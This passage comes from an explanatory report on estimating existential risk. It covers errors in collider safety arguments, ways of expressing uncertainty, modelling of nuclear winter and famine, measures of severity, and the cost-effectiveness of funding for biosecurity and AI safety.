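Ord and colleagues divide an argument into a theory, a model that applies the theory to the case, and a calculation. An error in any one of them can ruin the result:

- **Theory:** Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats it.
- **Model:** The designers of a 1954 American hydrogen bomb left out the contribution of one form of lithium. They expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15.
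- **Calculation:** NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

If each of an argument's three parts has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the whole argument has about a 3 in 1,000 chance of failing. Longer arguments have more places where an error can occur. The argument by Dar and colleagues has around 30 steps, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each step would also give a total of about 3 in 1,000, more than a million times the annual risk they calculated.

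Ord and colleagues looked at retractions to find out how common errors are. Journals in a large biomedical database had retracted about 6 papers in every 100,000. One statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. In another study, about 11 per cent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* were wrong, mostly because of rounding and copying errors. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1 to 2 per cent of the time.

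None of this measures how often risk assessments fail. Physicists checking whether an experiment could destroy the Earth presumably take more care than the average author, and a rounding error rarely changes a conclusion. But retraction counts leave out flaws that nobody has noticed. The collider reviews are a small sample, but critics found gaps in so many of their arguments that a failure rate of one in a thousand looks too low.

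### Is the last number just a guess?

The chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed is the hardest input to estimate, and the answer depends on it almost entirely. With the other two numbers unchanged, the total risk is:

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 2 in 1 billion |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion |

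A bad argument can have a true conclusion. The gaps in the Moon argument, for example, didn't make strangelets more likely to exist. If an argument fails, a reader should go back to roughly what they would have believed without it. For a collider, they might believe that the risk is very low, because a disaster would require several unlikely things to be true at once.

Ord and colleagues were less willing to assume this. Suppose society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the case for its safety has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. With 6.5 billion people at risk, the chance of disaster if that case is flawed must be below about 0.15 per cent. They thought it unwise to assume the chance was that low without further argument. But someone who puts it at one in a million would calculate an expected toll below one death and could easily approve the collider.

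The formula therefore can't turn a guess into a reliable estimate, but it does show that taking the report's figure at face value also involves a guess. The second term is smaller than the first only if the chance of catastrophe is below about one in a million even when the argument fails. A reader who ignores the second term implicitly assumes something like this.

The formula also applies to Ord and colleagues' own argument. Even if there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and the report's figure should stand, the estimate is about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

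### Independent arguments and independent reviewers

A second argument for safety can greatly reduce the risk from model error. If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. But as with the laboratory safeguards, that chance is much higher if one mistaken assumption could undermine both arguments.

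The failure of one safety argument sometimes strengthens another. Ellis and colleagues explain that a black hole would lose its electric charge through much the same physics as Hawking's radiation. If Hawking was wrong, black holes would probably keep their charge, and the Earth and the Sun would then have stopped billions of charged black holes made by cosmic rays, with no visible harm.

Reviewers need to be independent too. Four of the five people who wrote CERN's 2008 assessment worked in its own theory division, and one of them, Mangano, had also co-written the white dwarf paper that the assessment relied on. These ties make it more likely that they all missed the same problem, though they don't make them wrong. Johnson notes that anyone expert enough to judge the matter tends to have a stake in it. But distance from the field isn't enough either. The chaos theorist Otto Rössler calculated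 that the LHC might end the world in slightly more than five years, and a specialist in gravity dismissed his reasoning as inconsistent.

Kent recommends agreeing on an acceptable risk in advance, starting the research long before the experiment, and including experts with no stake in it. An institution can pay for such criticism itself, as CERN did when it helped fund Kent's work.

The physicist Francesco Calogero suggested having a blue team try to assess an experiment's risk objectively while a red team tries to show that the experiment is dangerous. The teams criticise each other's work over several rounds. Ord and colleagues recommend this, along with having other people repeat the calculations. They think such methods could often make errors several orders of magnitude less likely, but this estimate is not based on measurements.

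Corrections also have to reach the people who decide. Kent understood that the American government had approved RHIC partly on the basis of the original review, and knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to seek approval again after the revision. In April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to the uncorrected version.

### How to report ignorance

The simplest way to express doubt is to give a range. The revised limits from the Moon run from 2 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000 over RHIC's lifetime, depending on which natural collisions count as similar. This range is less misleading than a single figure from the middle, but it leaves out the assumptions under which the Moon sets no limit.

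A confidence rating adds a judgement about the evidence. An assessor might attach "high confidence" to the asteroid figure of 1 in 120,000 and "low confidence" to Ord's 1 in 10 for AI. But nobody can put "low" into a calculation, and two assessors may mean different things by it.

RAND went further and chose not to centre its report on probabilities. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes keeping them but adding two measures, Belief and Plausibility. Belief is the strength of the evidence for an outcome, and Plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it. Suppose you have seen three faces of a die, one with a star and two blank. Belief in rolling a star is 1/6, because one face has a star. Plausibility is 4/6, because the three hidden faces might have stars too. A single probability of 1/3, based on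 the visible faces, would not show that half the faces are unseen.

Lohn also considers two independent experts who are 15 and 20 per cent certain that an AI catastrophe will happen. The result depends on what they mean by the other 85 and 80 per cent:

| Meaning of the remainder | Rule for combining | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | Yager's or Dempster's | 32% | 100% |
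| "It won't happen" | Yager's | 3% | 32% |
| "It won't happen" | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |

In the first row, Belief is 1 − (0.85 × 0.80) = 0.32, and Plausibility is 100 per cent because neither expert has any evidence against a catastrophe. In the other rows, the experts agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 and on no catastrophe with a weight of 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is conflict. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which raises Plausibility to 0.32. Dempster's rule discards it and rescales the rest, giving 0.03 ÷ 0.71 = 4.2 per cent.

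Dempster's rule combines estimates of 15 and 20 per cent into 4.2 per cent because it treats the experts as two separate sources of evidence that a catastrophe is unlikely. If they have merely read the same articles, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which works more like an average and gives about 17 per cent here.

Each method has drawbacks. Dempster's rule hides the disagreement between the experts, Yager's mixes it with their ignorance, and pooling gives no extra weight to a second expert who brings new evidence. Probability distributions are more familiar, but the evidence rarely justifies the shape the analyst has to choose for them. Lohn concedes that experts may judge Belief and Plausibility less accurately than probability because they have had less practice. Plausibility is also a poor way to rank risks, because a danger that nobody has studied gets a value close to 100 per cent.

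In the collider example, these measures would remove the need to guess what happens if the argument is flawed. Belief in a catastrophe would be about one in a billion and Plausibility about one in a thousand. But with 6.5 billion people at risk, the expected toll could range from about 6 deaths to 6.5 million. The laboratory would still have to decide, under deep uncertainty, whether to switch the machine on.

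Lohn's most practical suggestion is to keep asking experts for a probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is for and against the catastrophe. One group might put the risk at 0.1 per cent and another at 25 per cent, even though both have the same low Belief of 0.05 per cent. The first group would think it had substantial evidence against a catastrophe, while the second would think hardly anyone knew anything either way. A policymaker could then ask the first group to produce its evidence.

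## How is the severity of a catastrophe estimated?

A probability means little unless the assessor specifies how severe the event must be. Hellman's estimate of about 1 per cent a year is for nuclear war, which could kill thousands of people or most of humanity. When Beard and colleagues surveyed the methods for estimating existential risk, they used the collapse of civilisation as their threshold. In a 2020 reply, summarised in GCRI's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, Seth Baum objected that most of the studies in the survey don't estimate how likely a hazard is to cause that collapse, so they don't measure the probability of existential catastrophe as Beard and colleagues define it.

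Baum splits that probability into two factors:

P(existential catastrophe) = P₁ × P₂

P₁ is the chance that the event happens, and P₂ is the chance that it is severe enough to count. Hellman's figure is an estimate of P₁ only.

To calculate P₂, an assessor has to judge how severe the event would be and also how severe an event must be to prevent recovery. Both are uncertain, so each needs a probability distribution. Here is an example for a large war, with invented numbers:

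| Share of humanity killed | Chance of that toll | Chance that it prevents recovery | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| 99% | 10% | 40% | 4% |

P₂ is the sum of the last column, 7 per cent. An assessor who considered only the most likely death toll, half of humanity, would have estimated P₂ as zero.

The third column depends on the hazard as well as the death toll. A pandemic that killed 90 per cent of people would leave farms, power stations and the climate intact, but a nuclear war would not. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, Baum finds it very uncertain even which asteroid impacts would cause civilisation to collapse, and proposes treating any asteroid wider than 100 metres as a possible global catastrophe. NASA's first survey looked for objects ten times that width.

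### From warheads to famine

Researchers estimate the severity of a nuclear war by following a chain of causes. The heat of an explosion can set fire to buildings kilometres away. The blast then puts out some fires and starts others. If there is enough to burn, separate fires may merge into a firestorm, whose strong column of rising air carries soot upwards. Rain and other processes remove soot from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay for years. It absorbs sunlight, which warms it and lifts it higher, and the ground below becomes darker, colder and drier.

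In 2022 Xia and colleagues followed the later links of this chain. They assumed six different amounts of soot in the stratosphere, used a climate model to calculate the cooling, and used models of crops and fisheries to calculate how much food each country would have in the second year after the war:

| Weapons used | Soot (million tonnes) | Direct deaths (millions) | People without food after two years (millions) |
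|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 27 | 255 |
| 250 | 16 | 52 | 926 |
| 250 | 27 | 97 | 1,426 |
| 250 | 37 | 127 | 2,081 |
| 500 | 47 | 164 | 2,512 |
| 4,400 | 150 | 360 | 5,341 |

The first five rows describe wars between India and Pakistan. The wars that use 250 weapons differ in how powerful those weapons are. In the last row, the targets are in the United States, Russia, China, France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom. In every case, famine threatens at least nine times as many people as the explosions kill.

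The smallest war cools the world's cropland by up to 1.5°C and cuts calories from crops by 7 per cent, which would be the largest fall since records began in 1961. The largest war cools cropland by up to 14.8°C and cuts those calories by about 90 per cent.

The number of people without food depends heavily on what the survivors do. Xia and colleagues assumed that international food trade stops, that people eat half of the grain now fed to animals, and that each country shares its food to keep as many people alive as possible. Under these assumptions, the smallest war leaves the world with 13.5 per cent more calories for people than in 2010, because feeding grain to animals wastes most of its calories. The 255 million go hungry because the food is in other countries and is not traded. By the same method, ending the food trade without any war would leave about 5 per cent of humanity, or 350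 million people, without food if farmers went on feeding animals as usual.

After the 500-weapon war, there would be enough food for everybody if people ate all the grain normally fed to animals, wasted no food at home and shared it equally across the world. This is unlikely, since more than 700 million people were undernourished in 2020, when food was plentiful. After the largest war, even equal sharing would not feed everybody, because the calories available to people would fall by 77 per cent.

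The estimates also leave out some factors that would reduce the harm, such as greenhouses and cold-tolerant crops, and others that would increase it, such as fuel and fertiliser shortages, radioactive contamination and stronger ultraviolet light.

### How much soot would reach the stratosphere?

Xia and colleagues took the amount of soot from earlier work, and the main scientific dispute is over that amount. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) compares two groups of modellers. Mills and colleagues concluded that such a war would cause a global nuclear winter, while a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, concluded that it would not. The groups disagreed about what kind of fire would follow and how to model the soot it produced.

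In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos simulated the fireballs, fires and climate after a war with one hundred 15-kiloton weapons. The simulated fires produced 3.7 million tonnes of soot, close to the 5 million that earlier researchers had assumed. But nearly all of it stayed below about 12 kilometres, where the weather soon removed it, and the effect on temperature was small. When they placed 5 million tonnes of soot between 9 and 13 kilometres up, their climate model produced about as much cooling as the earlier studies had found. The two groups therefore disagree about whether the soot would rise high enough to cause that cooling, though they agree fairly well on its effects if it did.

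Alan Robock and colleagues, who had studied the same war in 2007, made four objections: the simulated city had too little to burn, the wind was too strong, the simulation was too short, and it left out the heat that water vapour releases when it condenses into cloud. Reisner and colleagues' *Reply to Comment by Robock et al.* answers the first with new simulations over a range of fuel loads, and the second by pointing out that the wind, at 2.4 metres a second, was slow enough for a firestorm. Reisner and colleagues accepted that the effect of condensation needed more work.

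Modellers later found that moist smoke plumes rise much higher than dry ones. If a firestorm forms and the relative humidity is about 50 per cent or more, which is common in most of the world, soot can reach the stratosphere. This weakens the Los Alamos result considerably, but it doesn't show whether a given city would have a firestorm.

Both sides have cited forest fires as evidence. The fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20 put up to 20,000 tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, and sunlight then lifted it further, as Xia and colleagues' model predicts. Reisner and colleagues argue that large forest fires and volcanic eruptions support their finding that major cooling is highly unlikely after a limited war. But the smallest war in the table would have to produce at least 250 times as much soot as those fires did, and researchers cannot learn from forest fires how a modern city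 would burn.

Ross (2025) reports in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that since the 1980s, researchers at universities and civilian agencies have mostly predicted severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories have mostly doubted it. Ross thinks institutional interests help explain this split, because if a nuclear winter is likely, even a successful first strike could ruin the country that launched it. Those interests are a good reason for the laboratories and outside researchers to repeat each other's simulations, but they can't show who has modelled the smoke plume correctly.

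### Official reviews of the evidence

At the request of the US Congress, the National Academies published an independent review, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The review committee ran no models of its own, left out radioactive fallout, and did not estimate deaths. It proposed four scenarios for other researchers to model, with 2,000 warheads, 400, 150 and one. These assume that countries use only half their stockpiles, and even the largest has fewer than half the warheads in Xia and colleagues' worst case. The committee also recommended that several groups model the same scenarios and compare results, as climate scientists do for global warming.

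According to the National Academies, researchers can simulate the climate relatively well but know much less about how cities burn, what the smoke contains, and how ecosystems and societies would react. The committee did not say which of these gaps matters most, but the answer probably depends on the size of the war. If a hundred nuclear weapons were used, the height of the smoke could determine whether the result is a worldwide food crisis or a slight dip in temperature. With 47 million tonnes of soot in the stratosphere, the number of people without food could range from none to 2.5 billion, depending on trade and sharing. Extinction would require extreme cooling, and the main uncertainty there seems to be how much soot from the fires would reach the stratosphere, because no amount of sharing could make up for the harvests lost in the worst case.

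The United Nations last studied the effects of nuclear war in 1988. In December 2024 the General Assembly created a new scientific panel, whose remit includes radiation, climate, agriculture, health and the world economy (UNODA, *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*). Its chair, the physicist Ana María Cetto, told governments that the panel had 21 members and had split into groups on physical effects, direct harm to people and ecosystems, and failures that would spread through economies and governments (Cetto, *Briefing by Prof. Ana María Cetto*, 2025). The panel's report is due in 2027. In November 2026, Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) described the panel's work as still under way.

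### From famine to extinction

In the worst case in the table, about a billion people are still alive after two years. CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), the notice for a lecture by Xia's co-author Brian Toon, says published estimates range from no deaths to the whole population of the Earth. It explains that deaths from environmental change are harder to calculate than deaths from blast and burns. One reason is that societies might break down as harvests fail. NTI's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that food, water, power and finance are so closely linked that even a limited war could cause failures far from any explosion. But nobody has a tested model of how such failures would kill the remaining billion people.

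Whether humanity could survive a catastrophe depends partly on how many people are left. Conservation biologists call the smallest population with a good chance of lasting a minimum viable population. A common rule of thumb is 50 breeding adults to avoid severe inbreeding in the short term and 500 to keep enough genetic variety in the long term, though biologists dispute both numbers. The 2022 forecasting tournament set its threshold for extinction at 5,000 people, or one in 1.6 million of those alive today. A catastrophe that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave 800,000 people.

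The survivors are therefore unlikely to die out just because there are too few of them in total, but they might be scattered in groups too small to last. If there were 1,000 isolated groups, each with a 1 per cent chance of lasting, and their fates were independent, the chance that all of them would die out would be 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. But their fates would not be independent, because they would all be under the same darkened sky. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the cold is too severe for any group to survive, the chance of extinction is at least 5 per cent, however many groups there are.

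Refuges help most if they aren't exposed to the same danger. In Xia and colleagues' simulations, Australia could feed itself even after the largest war, mainly because its wheat harvest holds up, and New Zealand would suffer less than most countries. Both would probably receive refugees. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* calculates how New Zealand could feed its people on hardy crops if all trade ended, including trade with Australia. Its farmers would also need fuel and machine parts, much of which the country now imports.

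An island refuge offers less protection against a hazard that can spread to it. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes a 2024 warning by biologists about "mirror bacteria", synthetic organisms whose molecules are mirror images of those in natural life. The bacteria might escape the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and so infect a refuge's crops as well as its inhabitants.

Other researchers are looking for foods that need little or no sunlight, such as mushrooms, seaweed, sugar made from wood and protein from microbes that feed on methane. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* plans balanced diets for a winter caused by 150 million tonnes of soot, but people could produce such foods only if enough industry, energy and trade survived. Some of the work is still at the stage of checking whether a food is safe to eat. *Preliminary Automated Determination of Edibility of Alternative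 Foods* screens a concentrate made from red maple leaves for toxins.

The evidence is thinnest on whether survivors would rebuild. Koch and colleagues, cited by ÓhÉigeartaigh, estimate that epidemics killed about 90 per cent of the indigenous population of the Americas after Europeans arrived. Indigenous peoples still live there, so a loss on that scale needn't end a population. But colonisers took over much of the land, so nobody can tell from this case what the survivors would have rebuilt on their own.

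Farming arose independently in several parts of the world, which suggests that survivors could reinvent it, but industrialisation began only once. Survivors would have books to help them, but they might face a worse climate long after the soot had cleared, as well as the depleted fuels that Bostrom mentions. The National Academies raise the possibility that extra snow and ice would reflect enough sunlight to cause ice-age conditions.

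The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament in effect gave a nuclear catastrophe about a 2 per cent chance of killing everybody. The evidence on refuges and food makes a low figure plausible, but it is hardly enough to distinguish 2 per cent from 0.2 per cent, and it is even less informative about permanent collapse.

### Present deaths or lost generations

Even with a perfect forecast of a catastrophe, assessors would have to choose how to measure its severity. They could, for example, count only deaths among people now alive, or also count the future people who would never be born.

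Suppose a war has a 10 per cent chance of happening this century and would kill a billion people, after which the population would recover quickly. Suppose also that an engineered pathogen has a 0.1 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion people. The expected number of deaths is 100 million for the war and 8 million for the pathogen, so the war is the greater risk by that measure.

To apply the second measure, suppose that 10 billion people are born in every future century that humanity survives to see. If the risk of extinction in each of those centuries is r, the expected number of future people is

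10 billion × (1 − r) ÷ r

With r at 1 per cent, that comes to 990 billion. The pathogen's expected toll, counting both the living and the unborn, is then 0.1 per cent of 998 billion, or about a billion, which is ten times the war's. But if r is 1 in 6, humanity can expect only five more centuries and 50 billion more people. The pathogen's expected toll is then 58 million, and the war is again the greater risk. The pathogen is the greater risk only when the expected number of future people exceeds 92 billion. Whether counting future generations puts extinction first therefore depends partly on how safe the future would be.

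The case for counting future people is that their lives would matter as much as ours, and when someone is born seems a poor reason to ignore them. Greaves adds that human intelligence has allowed huge increases in population and living standards, and may one day allow people to settle beyond the Earth, so human extinction would plausibly destroy far more expected value than the extinction of another species.

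Some philosophers hold that creating happy people is not a benefit in the way that making existing people happy is. On their view, a person who is never born has lost nothing, unlike a person who starves. Measuring severity by the number of deaths also avoids guesses about distant centuries, and people who disagree about the value of future lives can still agree on it as a minimum. However, this measure treats the deaths of all 8 billion people as only eight times as bad as the deaths of one billion. It leaves out the end of every language, family and project that those people would have wanted to continue.

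Institutions can also choose an intermediate measure. For example, the Lancet Commission on global threats to health counts years of healthy life lost up to 2100 (Benton, 2026, *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100*). Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) write in *Existential Risk Assessment*, their reply to Baum, that even the term "existential catastrophe" can carry a value judgement. An assessor can leave that judgement to readers by publishing separate figures, such as one for extinction and one for permanent collapse.

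The two measures sometimes agree. If the war had just a 2 per cent chance of permanently preventing recovery, it would add 0.2 percentage points to the chance of losing the future, twice as much as the pathogen. The war would then be the greater risk by either measure, even with r at 1 per cent.

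## How do estimates of risk guide the choice of what to do?

Someone with a fixed sum to spend on existential risk wants to know how much safer the next billion dollars would make the world. As Baum and Barrett stress, spending may barely reduce a large risk, so the quantity that matters is marginal risk reduction, the fall in risk from one more unit of money or effort.

### What the next billion buys

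For a single project, the expected benefit per dollar is

(p × Δ × V) ÷ C

where p is the chance that the project works, Δ is the absolute reduction in risk if it does, V is the value of what the catastrophe would destroy, and C is the cost. "Absolute" means in percentage points, so cutting a 10 per cent risk by a tenth is a reduction of 1 point. Funders often count in basis points, which are hundredths of a percentage point.

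In an invented example, two risks both threaten extinction, so V is the same for each. The larger risk is 10 per cent, or 1,000 basis points. Each billion dollars spent on it pays for a research programme with a 2 per cent chance of removing 50 basis points, an average reduction of 1 basis point. The smaller risk is 10 basis points, but each billion dollars spent on it has an 80 per cent chance of halving whatever risk remains.

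| Billion spent | Average reduction if spent on the larger risk (basis points) | Average reduction if spent on the smaller risk (basis points) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 4 |
| Second | 1 | 2.4 |
| Third | 1 | 1.4 |
| Fourth | 1 | 0.9 |

A donor with $3 billion should spend all of it on the risk that is a hundred times smaller. A donor with $20 billion should spend $3 billion on that risk and $17 billion on the larger one. If a government has already spent $3 billion on the smaller risk, the next donor should fund the larger one instead.

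When one risk is large enough compared with another, size alone settles which to reduce first. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) gives an example in which the largest risk is 1 in 100,000 a year and the second largest is 1 in 10 billion. Cutting the largest by a tenth lowers the total risk 20,000 times as much as halving the second, and costs would have to differ by at least that much to reverse the order. Ord's estimates for AI and asteroids are as far apart as the two risks in this example. His estimates for AI and engineered pandemics differ only threefold, so costs could easily decide between those two.

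### The price of protection against engineered diseases

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, put numbers into a formula of this kind. They asked what it would cost to save a year of life by bringing every country's human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards:

cost per life-year = C ÷ (N × L × R)

Here N is the number of events expected in a century, L is the life-years each would destroy, and R is the share of the harm that the spending would prevent.

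Millett and Snyder-Beattie put the cost of the improvements at $250 billion over a century, starting from a World Bank estimate of $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year for the first five years. The World Bank also estimated that the improvements would prevent at least 20 per cent of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie used the same figure for ordinary attacks, but assumed that the risk of extinction would fall by only 1 per cent, because anyone trying to kill everybody would probably design a disease to defeat medical defences.

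For ordinary attacks, N comes from records. One report listed 24 biological crimes between 1990 and 2015 and 42 terrorist incidents between 1972 and 2014, or about one of each per year. States used biological weapons, or may have used them, 18 times in 85 years. For extinction, which has no record, Millett and Snyder-Beattie tried three approaches:

- **Survey:** participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave median chances of extinction by 2100 of 0.05 per cent from a natural pandemic and 2 per cent from an engineered one.
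- **Laboratory research:** an earlier risk assessment implied a 0.016 to 0.8 per cent chance each year that research on dangerous pathogens starts a pandemic. They assumed that 1 in 10,000 such pandemics would be an existential catastrophe, a figure they call "somewhat arbitrary".
- **Power law:** they extended curves for terrorism and war to events that kill more than 5 billion people, and assumed that a tenth of those would lead to extinction.

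| Threat | Expected events in a century | Cost per life-year saved |
|---|---|---|
| Attack that kills 1 to 10 people | 100 | $25 million to $250 million |
| Disaster that kills 10,000 to 100,000 | 1 | $250,000 to $2.5 million |
| Extinction (survey) | 0.0005 to 0.02 | $0.13 to $5 |
| Extinction (laboratory research) | 0.0000016 to 0.00008 | $31 to $1,600 |
| Extinction (power law) | 0.00005 to 0.00014 | $18 to $50 |

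Even on the most cautious figures, preventing extinction looks at least 100 times as cost-effective as preventing the other disasters. The $250 billion doesn't affect that comparison, because it appears in every row, but the assumption that better health systems would prevent 1 per cent of extinction-level attacks does affect it. If they would prevent only 0.01 per cent, the highest laboratory figure rises to $160,000, not far below the cost for an ordinary disaster.

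The largest guess is L, the number of life-years lost. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that without the catastrophe, 10 billion people would be alive at any time for the next 1.6 million years, roughly as long as *Homo erectus* lasted. That gives about 10^16 life-years. When they discounted future benefits by 5 per cent a year, the cost per life-year was $1,300 to $52,000 under the survey approach and $190,000 to $16 million under the other two. Rich countries generally consider $100,000 a reasonable price for a year of healthy life, so a government that discounts at this rate would consider the programme reasonably priced only if it trusted the conference survey.

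### What safety is worth and what it costs

Economists have also asked how much society should be willing to pay for safety from AI. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* ("OOMs" are orders of magnitude) summarises a 2025 analysis by the economist Jones. It suggests that the United States should spend between $300 billion and $1.5 trillion on AI safety, even if only people now alive count. That is 3,000 to 15,000 times the roughly $100 million that the whole world spent in 2024. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, likewise find that a planner acting for humanity would pay heavily to reduce even a small chance of extinction. If the planner couldn't remove the risk entirely, it might be better not to develop AI that can do all human work. That result can reverse if there is no limit to how much people benefit from extra wealth, though the planner would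 still pay a great deal for safety.

Such studies help a government decide how much to spend in total, but they are much less help in choosing between two safety projects. Nuño Sempere's *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (July 2026) uses headphones to explain why. Sempere once estimated that good headphones were worth at least $6,000 to him in productivity and peace of mind, but he wouldn't pay that because excellent ones cost less than $500. Similarly, removing one basis point (0.01 percentage points) of extinction risk saves, on average, 800,000 of the 8 billion people now alive. At $5,000 a life, about what the cheapest health charities need to save one, that is worth $4 billion. But a funder who can buy the same reduction elsewhere for $10 million shouldn't pay $4 billion for it.

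Sempere wrote the post some years before publishing it, for the charity evaluator SoGive, and proposes three prices for a basis point:

| Price | Advice | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| About $5.4 million | Fund eagerly at this price or below | The $3 billion to $15 billion available to funders, divided by a total risk of 7 to 30 per cent |
| $1.8 million to $1.25 billion, with a median of $27 million | Fund if the project is cheaper than AI safety research | The cost of the AI safety field so far, divided by the risk it has removed |
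| About $3 billion | Reject anything dearer | A worldwide effort by 10 to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years, which removes a risk of 100 per cent |

The first price is easy to check. If funders have $8 billion and the total risk is 15 per cent, or 1,500 basis points, they can afford to pay up to $5.3 million to remove each basis point. At a higher price, they would spend all their money before removing all the risk.

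Hardly any of the inputs are measurements. Sempere started from a count of 100 to 800 people working on AI safety in 2022, but used a wider range of 300 to 10,000. His figure for the risk those people have removed, 0.01 to 2 per cent, is his own judgement, and SoGive suspected it was too low. Sempere isn't sure that the field has reduced the risk at all, since people from the same community were involved in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The first and last prices also differ by a factor of more than 500, so many projects will fall between them. The thresholds are probably most useful for rejecting hopeless proposals early.

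A verdict can also depend on one disputed input. Vasco Grilo's *Longterm cost-effectiveness of Founders Pledge's Climate Change Fund* estimates that a charitable climate fund reduces existential risk by 0.64 basis points per $1 billion, which is below the paper's bar of 2.17. The calculation uses a 1 in 10,000 existential risk from climate change. With Ord's 1 in 1,000, the result would be about 6.4, well above the bar. The calculation also uses a figure of 2,340 tonnes of emissions avoided per dollar. That rate can't hold for large sums, because $1.6 billion would then cancel all the emissions the paper projects between 2020 and 2100.

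### Why a higher risk can weaken the case for reducing it

So far we have treated V, the value of what a catastrophe would destroy, as a fixed number. But preventing one catastrophe is worth less if another is likely to follow. In *High risk, low reward*, David Thorstad (2023) works out the consequences using a simple model from Ord.

Suppose every century that humanity survives has the same value v, and every century carries the same chance r of extinction. The chance of surviving the first century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving the first two is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

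v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r

The factor (1 − r)/r also appeared in the expected number of future people. If S is the sum in brackets, multiplying S by 1 − r gives the same sum without its first term, 1 − r. So S − (1 − r)S = 1 − r, and S = (1 − r)/r.

Now suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and later risks stay the same. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Surviving it brings this century's value, v, plus the value of all later centuries, v(1 − r)/r, which together make v/r. The gain is

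fr × v/r = fv

The risk r cancels out, so halving it gains the same amount whether it is high or low. Halving a risk of 20 per cent gains half a century, because it removes 10 percentage points of risk from a future worth 5 centuries. Halving a risk of 2 per cent gains the same, because it removes only 1 point but protects a future worth 50 centuries.

*Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks* reached nearly the same answer by a different route. It calculated how many more years humanity could expect to survive if people halved all non-natural risk between 2026 and 2125. Across a range of expert opinion that runs from about 7 to 77 per cent a century, the gain was 35 to 49 years, and it was smallest where the risk was highest. (The paper also converts these years into money, but gives two totals that contradict each other.)

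If a project removes a fixed number of percentage points of risk, *a*, it gains *av/r*, so it is worth less when the risk is higher. One point is worth a twentieth of a century when the risk is 20 per cent and half a century when it is 2 per cent. A funder whose estimate of total risk rises tenfold should therefore pay only a tenth as much for each basis point. That could be wrong if the higher estimate also means basis points are easier to remove, as it may when nobody has yet tried the obvious measures.

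Thorstad uses the biosecurity estimate to illustrate the mistake of ignoring background risk, the danger from everything else. If the total risk is Ord's 1 in 6 in every century, surviving this one gives humanity an expected 6 centuries, or 6 × 10^12 life-years for 10 billion people, instead of 10^16. The cost per life-year rises about 1,700-fold. The laboratory approach then gives $52,000 to $2.6 million per life-year, which overlaps with the cost for an ordinary disaster.

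That removes the enormous advantage of preventing extinction, but it doesn't show that the work is a waste. If the risk from engineered pandemics is 1 in 30, as Ord estimates, the same $250 billion programme costs about $125 per life-year, which is still an excellent price. Thorstad disputes the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value, far beyond any other good cause, but he accepts that some of this work may be worth funding for the sake of people alive today.

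He also tests whether more generous assumptions would rescue that claim. If each century is worth more than the last, with the tenth worth ten times the first, cutting this century's risk by a tenth gains half a century at a risk of 20 per cent and 50 centuries at 0.2 per cent. Growth raises the value of cutting risk, but far more for optimists about risk than for pessimists. Cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century, which is far more than any known project could do, still gains only five-ninths of a century if the risk is 20 per cent.

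### If the danger is temporary

The usual reply is that the risk won't stay high. On this view, which Carl Sagan called the "time of perils", humanity has acquired dangerous technology before learning to manage it, and will be much safer if it gets through the next few centuries. Suppose the risk is r for N centuries, including this one, and then falls permanently to a lower level s. Thorstad shows that cutting this century's risk by a fraction f now gains

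fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − s)/s

The first term can't exceed fv. The second can be huge, because it contains the value of a long, safe future. With r at 20 per cent, a cut of a tenth is worth this many centuries:

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
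| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

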